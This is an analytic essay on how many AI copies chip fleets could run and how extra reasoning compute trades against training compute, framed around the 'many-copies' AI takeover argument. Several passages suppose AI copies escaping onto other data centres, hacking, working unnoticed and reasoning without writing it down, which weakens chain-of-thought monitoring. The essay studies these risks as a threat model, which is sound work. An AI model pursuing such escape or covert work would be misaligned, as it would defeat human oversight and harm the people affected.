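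Epoch AI then scaled this up to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million. Together they could produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At ten tokens per second per copy, that is enough for 2 billion copies with the short prompts and 50 million with the long ones. The drop comes partly from memory and partly from input processing, since with the long prompts the chips process 128 tokens of input for every token they write. A copy that keeps its cache between steps would avoid much of that processing. Still, a copy working on a long project would use far more of the chips' capacity than one answering short questions, and the copies in a takeover would mostly be working on long projects.

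Memory also affects how many copies a developer has to give up to make each one faster. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) examines this trade-off for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. He imagines 1,000 specialised inference chips, with as much computing power as 100,000 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If each chip holds one set of parameters and as many caches as will fit, the chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the developer instead spreads each set of parameters over ten chips and runs only ten copies from each set, the chips can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

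Making each copy 30 times as fast thus reduces the number of copies by 99.8%, and total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. The fast copies use the chips less efficiently because each reading of the parameters serves only ten of them. Over a modest range, cutting the number of copies to a tenth makes each one roughly ten times as fast, but at high speeds the same gain requires a much larger cut. A small, fast population therefore does less total work than a large, slow one on the same chips, although it could still finish sooner on a task in which each step has to wait for the previous one.

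Dean expects the leading AI company to choose something in between. He forecasts 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second at the end of that year. (His summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.) These copies would do AI research on only 6% of the company's compute. Dean keeps the share low because he thinks additional AI researchers would be short of compute for their experiments, which get 35% of the company's compute by the end of 2027 in his forecast.

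The forecast depends on the rest of the scenario, in which the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more intelligent. For hardware, Dean expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then.

### Hundreds of millions of agents

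The most recent estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and manufacturers can't produce fast enough. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of an October 2026 Epoch AI report, uses projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build. It then multiplies that total by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here means a single session, running without pause, of the kind of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

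With today's most capable models, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running around the clock works 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, so roughly 33 million to 170 million agents would be running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

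Some of this hardware won't be running by the end of 2027, since data centres take time to build. The figures also include every chip produced worldwide over three years, with none set aside for training new models or for anything besides agents. They compare only hours worked, so an agent that spends a night on a task it can't do counts as much as one that succeeds.

Li and Bye also doubt that there will be enough paying work. If only 20% of the hardware served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their recent trend continued. The likely result is lower prices, idle chips or both. Idle chips would be the kind of spare capacity for running copies that worried Karnofsky.

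Converting the other estimates to copies at ten tokens per second makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Chips | Tokens per second | Copies at ten tokens per second | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 220 million | 22 million | 7 million workers |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's inference chips | 116 million | 12 million | 20 million researchers |
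| Dean | 6% of the leading company's compute, end of 2027 | 258 million | 26 million | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | All GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 | 500 million to 20 billion | 50 million to 2 billion | Tokens per second only |

Published estimates of how many copies a single company could run range from 600,000 to 20 million, but they are all within a factor of about two if every copy runs at the same speed. The agreement between the two OpenAI estimates means that people can work out roughly how many tokens a company's chips produce, and that the estimates differ mostly in how many tokens they count as one worker. Dean's figure is close to the others partly by coincidence, because he assumes a much larger model running on a small share of a much larger fleet of chips.

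### The training run and the fleet

With present figures, Karnofsky's 2022 ratio gives a far smaller population than he calculated. A large training run today might take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at least as much as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A model that needs 300 billion FLOP per token, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second at ten tokens per second:

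*10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (3 × 10¹² FLOP per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 1 million years*

The compute used for training could run about a million copies for a year, compared with Karnofsky's 300 million. The figure is lower because the training run uses 10,000 times less compute than he assumed, while running a copy takes only about 33 times less. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run 3.9 million copies at once, by the reasoning Davidson used to get 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

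Developers own far more chips than they train on, so this objection doesn't seriously weaken the argument. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 40% of that speed, about 29,000 of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s by the end of 2025, so the run would have used about 3% of its capacity. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and uses chips less efficiently, but even at 10% of peak speed, the run would have used only about 12%.

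The rest of the fleet serves customers, generates training data and runs experiments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute, even without counting the chips that serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI's inference chips performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per day, so every ten days they performed about as many operations as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

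Training compute is therefore no longer a good guide to how many copies a developer could run. It was a sensible proxy in 2022, because a developer that could carry out an enormous training run must at least have had the chips for it. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP now needs only a small part of a leading developer's fleet, so the number of copies depends on the size of the whole fleet. A developer could halve its training compute and still run as many copies as before, or more if the new model were smaller.

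Any one developer has only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the AI compute in operation. It also estimates that the five labs with the most compute had less than half of the total between them. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology or robotics.

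How much of this supply to count depends on the kind of takeover. Copies that stay on their developer's chips are limited by the size of its fleet, while for copies that could spread to other people's chips, as Karnofsky imagined, the limit is closer to the whole world's stock. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers is for 480,000 H100-equivalents. The world had about 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, which would support some 230 million workers at the same rate. That is an upper bound for escaped copies, since they would have to take over nearly every AI data centre on Earth to reach it, including many whose chips are older or less suited to running large models.

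The distinction may matter less in future. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continue, they will have 40% within two and a half years and about 80% within five. The industry analyst Dylan Patel expects this sooner. He predicts that the two companies will have most of the world's compute by 2028, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else (interview with Dwarkesh Patel, 2026, *Dylan Patel*). More of the world's copies would then be of the same few models, which would make premise 5, coordination, somewhat easier to satisfy.

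### How fast the number is growing

The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes a surge in 2023, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will gradually slow to match it.

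The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses Epoch AI's inference index to measure it, and finds that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate the number of copies of a fixed model would double about every five and a half months. One year is a short record, however, and Epoch AI expects a slower 3.4-fold annual growth in the long run. Memory speed has been growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, so computing power should eventually become the limit. (Cheaper models would add to this growth.)

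More capacity doesn't necessarily mean spare copies. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. If that continues, customers will keep most chips busy. Li and Bye, by contrast, consider a glut possible, though the two forecasts cover different periods and neither is very certain. Busy chips would make it harder for copies to do much other work unnoticed, since customers would presumably complain when their own tasks slowed down.

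### Tasks that AIs can do

These figures don't measure how many people AIs could replace. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees in 2025, because there were many tasks that people could do but GPT-5 couldn't, however much inference compute it used. Most jobs include some such tasks, and a worker who can do nine-tenths of a job may be of little use without someone to do the rest.

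Models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap hasn't closed. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Their figure of 20 million researchers is therefore a forecast of what the chips could support once a model reaches expert level.

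Epoch AI expects its count of human-equivalent workers to become more meaningful as AIs take on a wider range of tasks. It also expects the count to eventually understate their effect, because AIs will do things that no person can, which such a count can't measure.

The tasks that a given model can do also depend on how many tokens it uses. If a model fails at a task with 1 million tokens but succeeds with 10 million, its developer can get it to do the task by paying for the extra tokens. The same chips then supply a tenth as many workers for that task as they would if 1 million tokens had been enough.

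## What more computation per task buys

A model that fails a task sometimes succeeds when given ten times as many tokens. This depends largely on whether its answer can be checked and how close it already was to succeeding.

### Reasoning, repetition and search

One way to use more computation on a task is to have a reasoning model produce a longer chain of thought, the intermediate tokens it generates before its answer. A model that answers immediately can do only a few tokens' worth of computation on the question. Writing down partial results lets the model read them back and build on them, and it may also detect a mistake and start again. The model generates these tokens one after another, so a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as long to produce.

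Repeated attempts can all run at the same time. The software gives the model the same question many times, and the attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. In best-of-N sampling, a checker then scores N answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. The checker may be a set of software tests or a verifier, which is a second model trained to recognise good answers. Without a checker, the software can return the most common answer.

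In search, the model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores each partial solution, and the software drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. This avoids completing attempts that went wrong early, but it needs a verifier that can assess incomplete work.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

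*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

With a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and a hundred give 99.4%. A problem that is ten times as hard, in the sense that the model solves it a tenth as often, needs about ten times as many attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
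| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three problems | 2% | 15% | 48% | 80% |

The average score rises by about 32 percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts between 10 and 1,000. Repetition alone can therefore make the score rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts when a test's problems vary widely in difficulty.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) often found this pattern in practice. A DeepSeek coding model attempted SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. With one attempt at each problem, the model solved 15.9%. With 250 attempts it solved 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have been enough to reach 58%. It took 250 because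 the model could solve some problems easily and others almost never.

In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so they apply in practice only if there is a way to pick out the right attempt. Software tests can often do this for code, and proof checkers can do it for formal mathematics. Without such a check, choosing one of a hundred attempts at random is no better than making a single attempt.

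A vote helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right in 5% of attempts but makes the same mistake in 20%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *OpenAI o1*, a set of notes on the o1 model, reports that it scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem and 83.3% with a vote among 64 attempts, which took 64 times the computation.

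An imperfect checker also limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, about 84% of the answers that pass will be right. If the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, only about 9% of the answers that pass will be right, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. A checker that seems very reliable on ordinary problems can therefore pass mostly wrong answers on hard ones, where people most want extra attempts.

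In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a verifier on a public dataset of human judgements about steps in mathematical solutions, but best-of-N sampling easily exploited its errors. They got better results by having their own model finish each partial solution many times and training the verifier to predict how often the model would succeed.

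They then compared ways of spending the same amount of computation on 500 high-school competition problems. The model was Google's PaLM 2-S*, which they had trained further to revise its own answers or to judge individual steps. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On easier problems, it often worked better to have the model revise one answer repeatedly, since its first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder problems tended to benefit more from separate attempts or search, which could explore different approaches. By choosing the best method for each level, Snell and colleagues matched best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the computation. (They left out the cost of working out how difficult each problem was.)

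### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can also get better answers by training a better model, so the value of extra inference depends on how much training it can replace. Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, before reasoning models existed. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board.

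Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests promising moves and a search explores where they lead. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with 1,024 matches per pair. During training, the search built a tree of 64 positions for each move. On the 9×9 board, he then varied the tree size from 1 to 512 positions.

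For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about a fifteenth as much computation per move to play equally well. Fifteen is 1.18 orders of magnitude, so one order of magnitude more computation per move could replace about 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute. Jones was surprised that computation during play could so easily replace training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

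His largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly three million times less than GPT-3's. Hex also suits search unusually well because the software has the exact rules and can check who has won, whereas most work has neither advantage.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, including tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought, across several kinds of AI. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut one kind of compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, cutting training compute tenfold took about 30 times as many samples. They expected combinations of techniques to cut compute by a factor of 100 or 1,000 at most, because the techniques often work in similar ways and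 interfere with each other.

They made an exception for tasks where checking is cheap and failure costs little. There they thought a developer could usefully spend six more orders of magnitude on inference and save three on training. They expected few economically important tasks to be like this, but suggested hacking and chip design as possible examples. Hacking matters for the many-copies argument, since an AI trying to take over would probably want to break into other computers, and an attacker can often tell at once whether an attack worked. (In a real attack, though, failed attempts may alert the defenders.)

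Snell and colleagues tested the exchange directly by comparing their model with one about 14 times larger that answered without extra computation. They gave each the same total compute for training and use together. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train on the same text and 14 times as much to run for each token, and the smaller one can spend the difference on longer work. Suppose both train on *X* tokens and the larger one produces *Y* tokens in use. By the rules of 6 FLOP per parameter for training and 2 for inference, the smaller model can produce this many times as many tokens on each question:

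*14 + 39 × X / Y*

The smaller model can use 404 times as many tokens on each question if the larger model produces a tenth as many tokens in use as it was trained on, but only 18 times as many if the larger model produces ten times as many as it was trained on. In the experiment, extra inference was often the better choice when use was light. When use was heavy, it was still better on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones. Extra inference achieved very little on the hardest questions. A large population of copies working for months would count as heavy use, so a better-trained model would usually help them more than extra inference.

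Later experiments found much larger gains on some mathematics problems. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after researchers chose the best way for it to use extra computation. A model with 7 billion parameters beat o1. But the best method varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Competition problems also have short, definite answers, so these results don't show that a small model could do a large model's work in general.

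### The o1 and o3 results

OpenAI's chart for o1 shows its AIME accuracy rising in roughly a straight line as the model uses more computation per problem. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation by roughly the same factor. If using ten times as much computation adds a certain number of points, adding the same number again takes a hundred times the original computation, and doing so a third time takes a thousand times.

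Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, adds that brute force can produce the same kind of line. Given enough repeated attempts, much weaker models have success rates that follow an S-shaped curve, and its long middle section looks straight on a logarithmic axis. The chart therefore couldn't show that o1 used its tokens more cleverly than a weaker model making many guesses. Ord guessed that o1 did, since otherwise OpenAI would hardly have needed so long to develop it.

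OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule for transforming grids from a few examples. According to a chart that Forethought reproduces, versions of o1 scored between 25% and 32%, while o3 scored 76% on a low-compute setting and 88% on a high-compute one. The organisers first put the cost of the low setting at about $20 a task. The high setting cost about $3,000, or about 150 times as much, for a score 12 points higher.

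In April 2025 the organisers raised their estimate for o3's low setting to $200 a task. Ord (2025) inferred that the high setting cost about $30,000 a task. Either way, o3 on its high setting showed what was possible but was far too expensive for practical work.

Changing the software around a model can sometimes raise its score while lowering the cost. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in which the model has to learn unfamiliar environments by acting in them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that run cost $26,000, and the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, the same model scored 99.9% for $19,000.

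### Ord's rule of thumb

Ord combined the older results into a formula, which Forethought published in February 2025:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference*

A hundredfold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude, which the formula converts to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about 25 times as much. The conversion factor of 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1, for which Ord cites work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson. Jones's Hex players give 0.85, AlphaCode gives 0.67, and the estimate for tasks with easily checked answers gives 0.5. So 0.7 is a reasonable middle value, but it comes from a board game and a handful of systems built before o1.

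In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the rule on recent language models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with roughly 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training with a tenth of the compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which would match the 0.7 rule almost exactly.

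But 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which implies a value of 0.86. These figures also count tokens, and smaller models use less computation per token. If the models with more training were about three times as large, as the Chinchilla rule implies, the less-trained ones needed about 4.6 times as much computation, and an order of magnitude of inference would be worth about 1.5 orders of magnitude of training. The groups also contain models from different developers and dates, so they differ in more than training compute. The comparison supports the claim that an order of magnitude of inference can replace roughly one of training, but it can't confirm a figure as precise as 0.7.

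The formula also has no upper limit, whereas real models do. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that, in every period, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. On most of the tests, newer models kept improving up to a higher number of tokens. A model can reach this limit because it lacks necessary knowledge, or because neither it nor its checker can tell a good answer from a bad one.

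Ord uses the rule to suggest that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, given 10,000 times as much inference, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ (the formula gives 10²⁶·⁸). That would save about three orders of magnitude of training compute, the top of the two-to-three range that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible for most tasks, and they expected savings that large only from combining techniques. Ord acknowledges the limits, but points out that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without its performance levelling off. However, o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single trained model could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase. The rule seems usable for increases of perhaps a hundredfold, and beyond that only where answers are easy to check.

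Even within that range, the value of extra inference varies greatly from task to task. Ord expects it to help most with problems that people solve by methodical reasoning or that take them a long time. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model, trained with nine times as much compute, scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, where models deal with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. Two models at three settings each are weak evidence for any general law, but they are enough to show that the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on the kind of work.

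The uneven benefit of longer reasoning matters because a developer, or an AI, can decide how much computation to use on each task. A bigger pre-trained model uses more computation on everything it does, while longer reasoning can be reserved for the few problems where it helps. A population of copies could therefore use a thousand times the usual amount of computation on one software vulnerability and very little on writing emails.

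### How much recent progress came from longer reasoning

Training could have improved reasoning models by making their answers better at any given length, or by teaching them to use much longer answers. Only longer answers make every use of the model more expensive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects with data on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and an updated Sonnet 3.5, the earlier model he assumes it came from.

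Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. The older model scored slightly below the line at the same number of tokens, and he attributed that gap to reinforcement learning. He attributed the rest of the improvement, further up the line, to using more tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
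|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the additional 28 points required answers up to 30 times as long. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to each source. They treated Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning turned off as using no extra inference. Ord's method accounts for the fact that, even in that mode, its answers were about twice as long as the older model's.

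Ord's analysis covers one pair of models from one company. Its division of the gain between training and additional tokens is slightly artificial, because the older model had never learned to make good use of 30 times as many tokens and might have gained little from longer answers without the training. The division is still right for working out running costs, since a developer pays for training once but for the additional tokens every time the model is used.

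Ord also argues that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to improve a model at a fixed reasoning length. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as 100 times as much inference. Labs could make such increases at first because they started from so little. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training compute, another 10,000-fold increase isn't feasible, so Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from more reasoning tokens. That conclusion doesn't cover gains from better pre-training, which have since resumed.

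Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts an increase in tokens as inference scaling only when performance improves because the AI's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens because it can now complete a ten-hour job instead of a one-hour job, its cost per hour of human work hasn't changed, so the increase doesn't count.

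This objection counts against extending Ord's conclusion to later models that use more tokens mostly because they take on longer tasks. It doesn't undermine his Sonnet comparison, where both models answered the same questions. Redwood's definition is also better for estimating the number of human-equivalent workers, which depends on how much computation an AI needs to do a day of human work.

### Hard problems with little written reasoning

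Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by making models answer immediately and estimating how long a person would need for problems that a model gets right half the time. Across 43 benchmarks, this time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the equivalent figure for models that could reason in writing had grown about twice as fast, so written reasoning still accounted for much of the progress.

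GPT-6 Astra then broke the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the model solved so many of the problems that it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Going from 3 minutes to 25 took a few months, when at the old rate it would have taken about three years.

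Better pre-training seems to be a large part of the reason. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) finds that models with lower pre-training loss are better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some architecture changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that points the same way. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't itself reduce a model's loss. The fall in loss from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 in 2026 therefore came from an improvement in the underlying model, not from longer answers.

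A problem that one model solves only by reasoning at length may need little or no written reasoning from a later one. Better models can also finish long jobs sooner. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Developers will probably use some of that saving for harder problems, where long reasoning still helps.

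Fewer written tokens don't always mean less computation. The Information has reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. Such a model performs more operations per token than the usual 2 per parameter. If the report is right, some of Astra's unwritten reasoning takes extra computation that doesn't show up in its token count, so an estimate based on tokens alone would overstate how many copies the chips could run.

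## How longer thinking reduces the number of copies

Premise 2 of the many-copies argument is that a human-level system takes vastly more compute to train than to run. If the system can do a person's job only by thinking at length about each task, each copy takes more compute to run but the system takes no more to train, so the chips that trained it can run fewer copies.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, raised this objection in January 2025 in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. OpenAI had announced o3 a few weeks earlier, and Kidd put its cost at about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle on the highest setting. He argues that if the first human-level systems cost that much per task, Karnofsky's scenario is "much less plausible". He expected leading models to cost roughly 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed,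 leaving less of a deployment overhang. He therefore became less worried about AIs that win through numbers or speed, and slightly more worried about AIs that are much cleverer than people.

Kidd's factor of 1,000 would reduce Karnofsky's 300 million copies running for a year to 300,000, though Kidd doesn't apply it to Karnofsky's figures. This smaller number is still more than the number of people Intel or Google employed when Karnofsky wrote, but far too few to rival humanity in numbers.

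The factor is a loose guess. ARC-AGI's designers chose puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AIs, and Kidd mentions that the average worker on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scores 75%. The price of having an AI solve one is therefore a poor guide to the price of having it do ordinary remote work. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers by 1,000 would also be a mistake, because the estimate already includes the cost of reasoning at GPT-5's usual length. Only longer reasoning would reduce it further.

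### Fewer copies or slower ones

Ord put the objection in more general terms a month later in his essay for Forethought. He starts from Amodei's estimate that the chips used for training could run millions of copies. He considers that number important because it determines how much effect a new model can have on the day it is ready. If its developer reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times more inference on each task, the number of copies that can work at once falls by a factor of 100.

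In a footnote, Ord adds that one could equally think of the copies as 100 times slower. Suppose a developer's chips run 1 million copies and each finishes ten tasks a day, for a total of 10 million tasks. If every task now takes 100 times as many tokens, the same chips finish 100,000 tasks a day. The developer could reach that total with 1 million copies, each taking ten days per task, or with 10,000 teams of 100 copies, each team finishing ten tasks a day.

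Whether extra computation delays the answer depends on how the developer uses it. Separate attempts can run side by side without delay, but a chain of thought 100 times as long takes about 100 times as long to write. The developer could recover some of that time by running each copy faster on the same chips, but in Dean's figures for the *AI 2027* scenario, making each copy 30 times as fast cut total output by 93%. Long chains also need larger caches, so they can reduce the number of copies by more than the extra tokens alone would.

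Amodei described AIs that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. With 100 times as much computation per task, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed. Many slow copies might still do well at research that takes years anyway, but they would do badly at anything that requires reacting before people do, such as using a stolen password before its owner changes it.

### Two ways to get the same improvement

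In his October 2025 version, Ord says the model could work on 1% as many tasks as "an equally powerful pre-trained model" could. This figure leaves out that the pre-trained model would probably be larger, and so cost more to run. Ord accounts for this in an appendix, where he estimates that each tenfold increase in training compute roughly triples the cost of running a model.

Suppose a developer wants an improvement worth 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training. The first way to get it is to train with 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule the model and its training text grow equally, so each becomes about five times larger:

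*5 × parameters × 5 × training tokens = 25 × training compute*

Running the larger model takes five times as much computation per token. If the number of tokens per task stays the same, each task also takes five times as much computation.

The second way is to keep the same model and let it think for longer. By Ord's rule of thumb, an order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. The developer therefore needs 1.4 ÷ 0.7 = 2 orders of magnitude more inference, so each task uses 100 times as much inference compute.

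The number of copies then depends on the developer's fleet. If the developer starts with 1 million copies and each keeps its original pace, the results are:

| | Same fleet | Fleet 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Model five times larger | 200,000 copies | 5 million copies |
| 100 times more inference per task | 10,000 copies | 250,000 copies |

On the same fleet, the larger model cuts the number of copies to a fifth, and longer thinking cuts it to a hundredth. Longer thinking therefore leaves 5% as many copies as the larger model does, rather than Ord's 1%.

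The gap is much wider if the developer that trains the larger model also gains more chips to run it. That developer then has 25 times as many chips and needs five times as many per copy, so it can run five times as many copies as it started with. A developer that relies on longer thinking and buys no chips can run 10,000 copies, or 0.2% as many as its rival. This case is closest to the original many-copies argument, in which a developer runs copies on its training hardware and so has more hardware for them after each larger training run.

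Whether a larger run really requires a larger fleet depends on how many chips the developer already has. If a 100-day run used all of them, a run 25 times larger would take almost seven years on the same chips, so the developer would have to buy more. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would have needed only about 3% of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025. A run 25 times larger would have needed about three-quarters of them, which is possible, though it would have left few to serve customers. (If reinforcement learning used the chips so inefficiently that the original run needed 12%, the larger one wouldn't have fitted.)

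For a leading developer today, then, comparing the two methods on the same fleet is fairer than it would have been in 2022. Both methods could also be compared on a fleet 25 times larger. Customers who want longer reasoning give a developer a good reason to buy more chips. With 25 times as many, it could run 250,000 copies that think for 100 times as long, which is still only a quarter of the original million.

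These results also depend on the factor of 0.7, which Ord took from a range of 0.5 to 1. At 1, the developer needs 25 times more inference, and at 0.5 it needs about 630 times more, so the same fleet can run between 1/25 and about 1/630 as many copies. Across that whole range, the larger model allows more copies than longer thinking does. It would lose this advantage only if an order of magnitude of inference were worth more than two orders of magnitude of training, and no estimate so far is that high. A developer could widen the gap by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

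### When only some tasks need long thinking

All these figures apply only if the copies need the extra computation for every task. Ord doesn't think they do, since a developer can reserve long reasoning for the problems that need it.

Suppose a share *s* of tasks needs *k* times the usual computation and the rest need the usual amount. Then:

*average cost per task = (1 − s) + s × k*

If 5% of tasks need 100 times as much, the average is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95. The chips can do 1 ÷ 5.95, or about 17%, as many tasks as before, rather than 1%. Starting from the equivalent of 7 million workers, that leaves about 1.2 million instead of 70,000. The result for other shares is:

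| Share of tasks that need more | Work left if they need 100 times as much | Work left if they need 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% |
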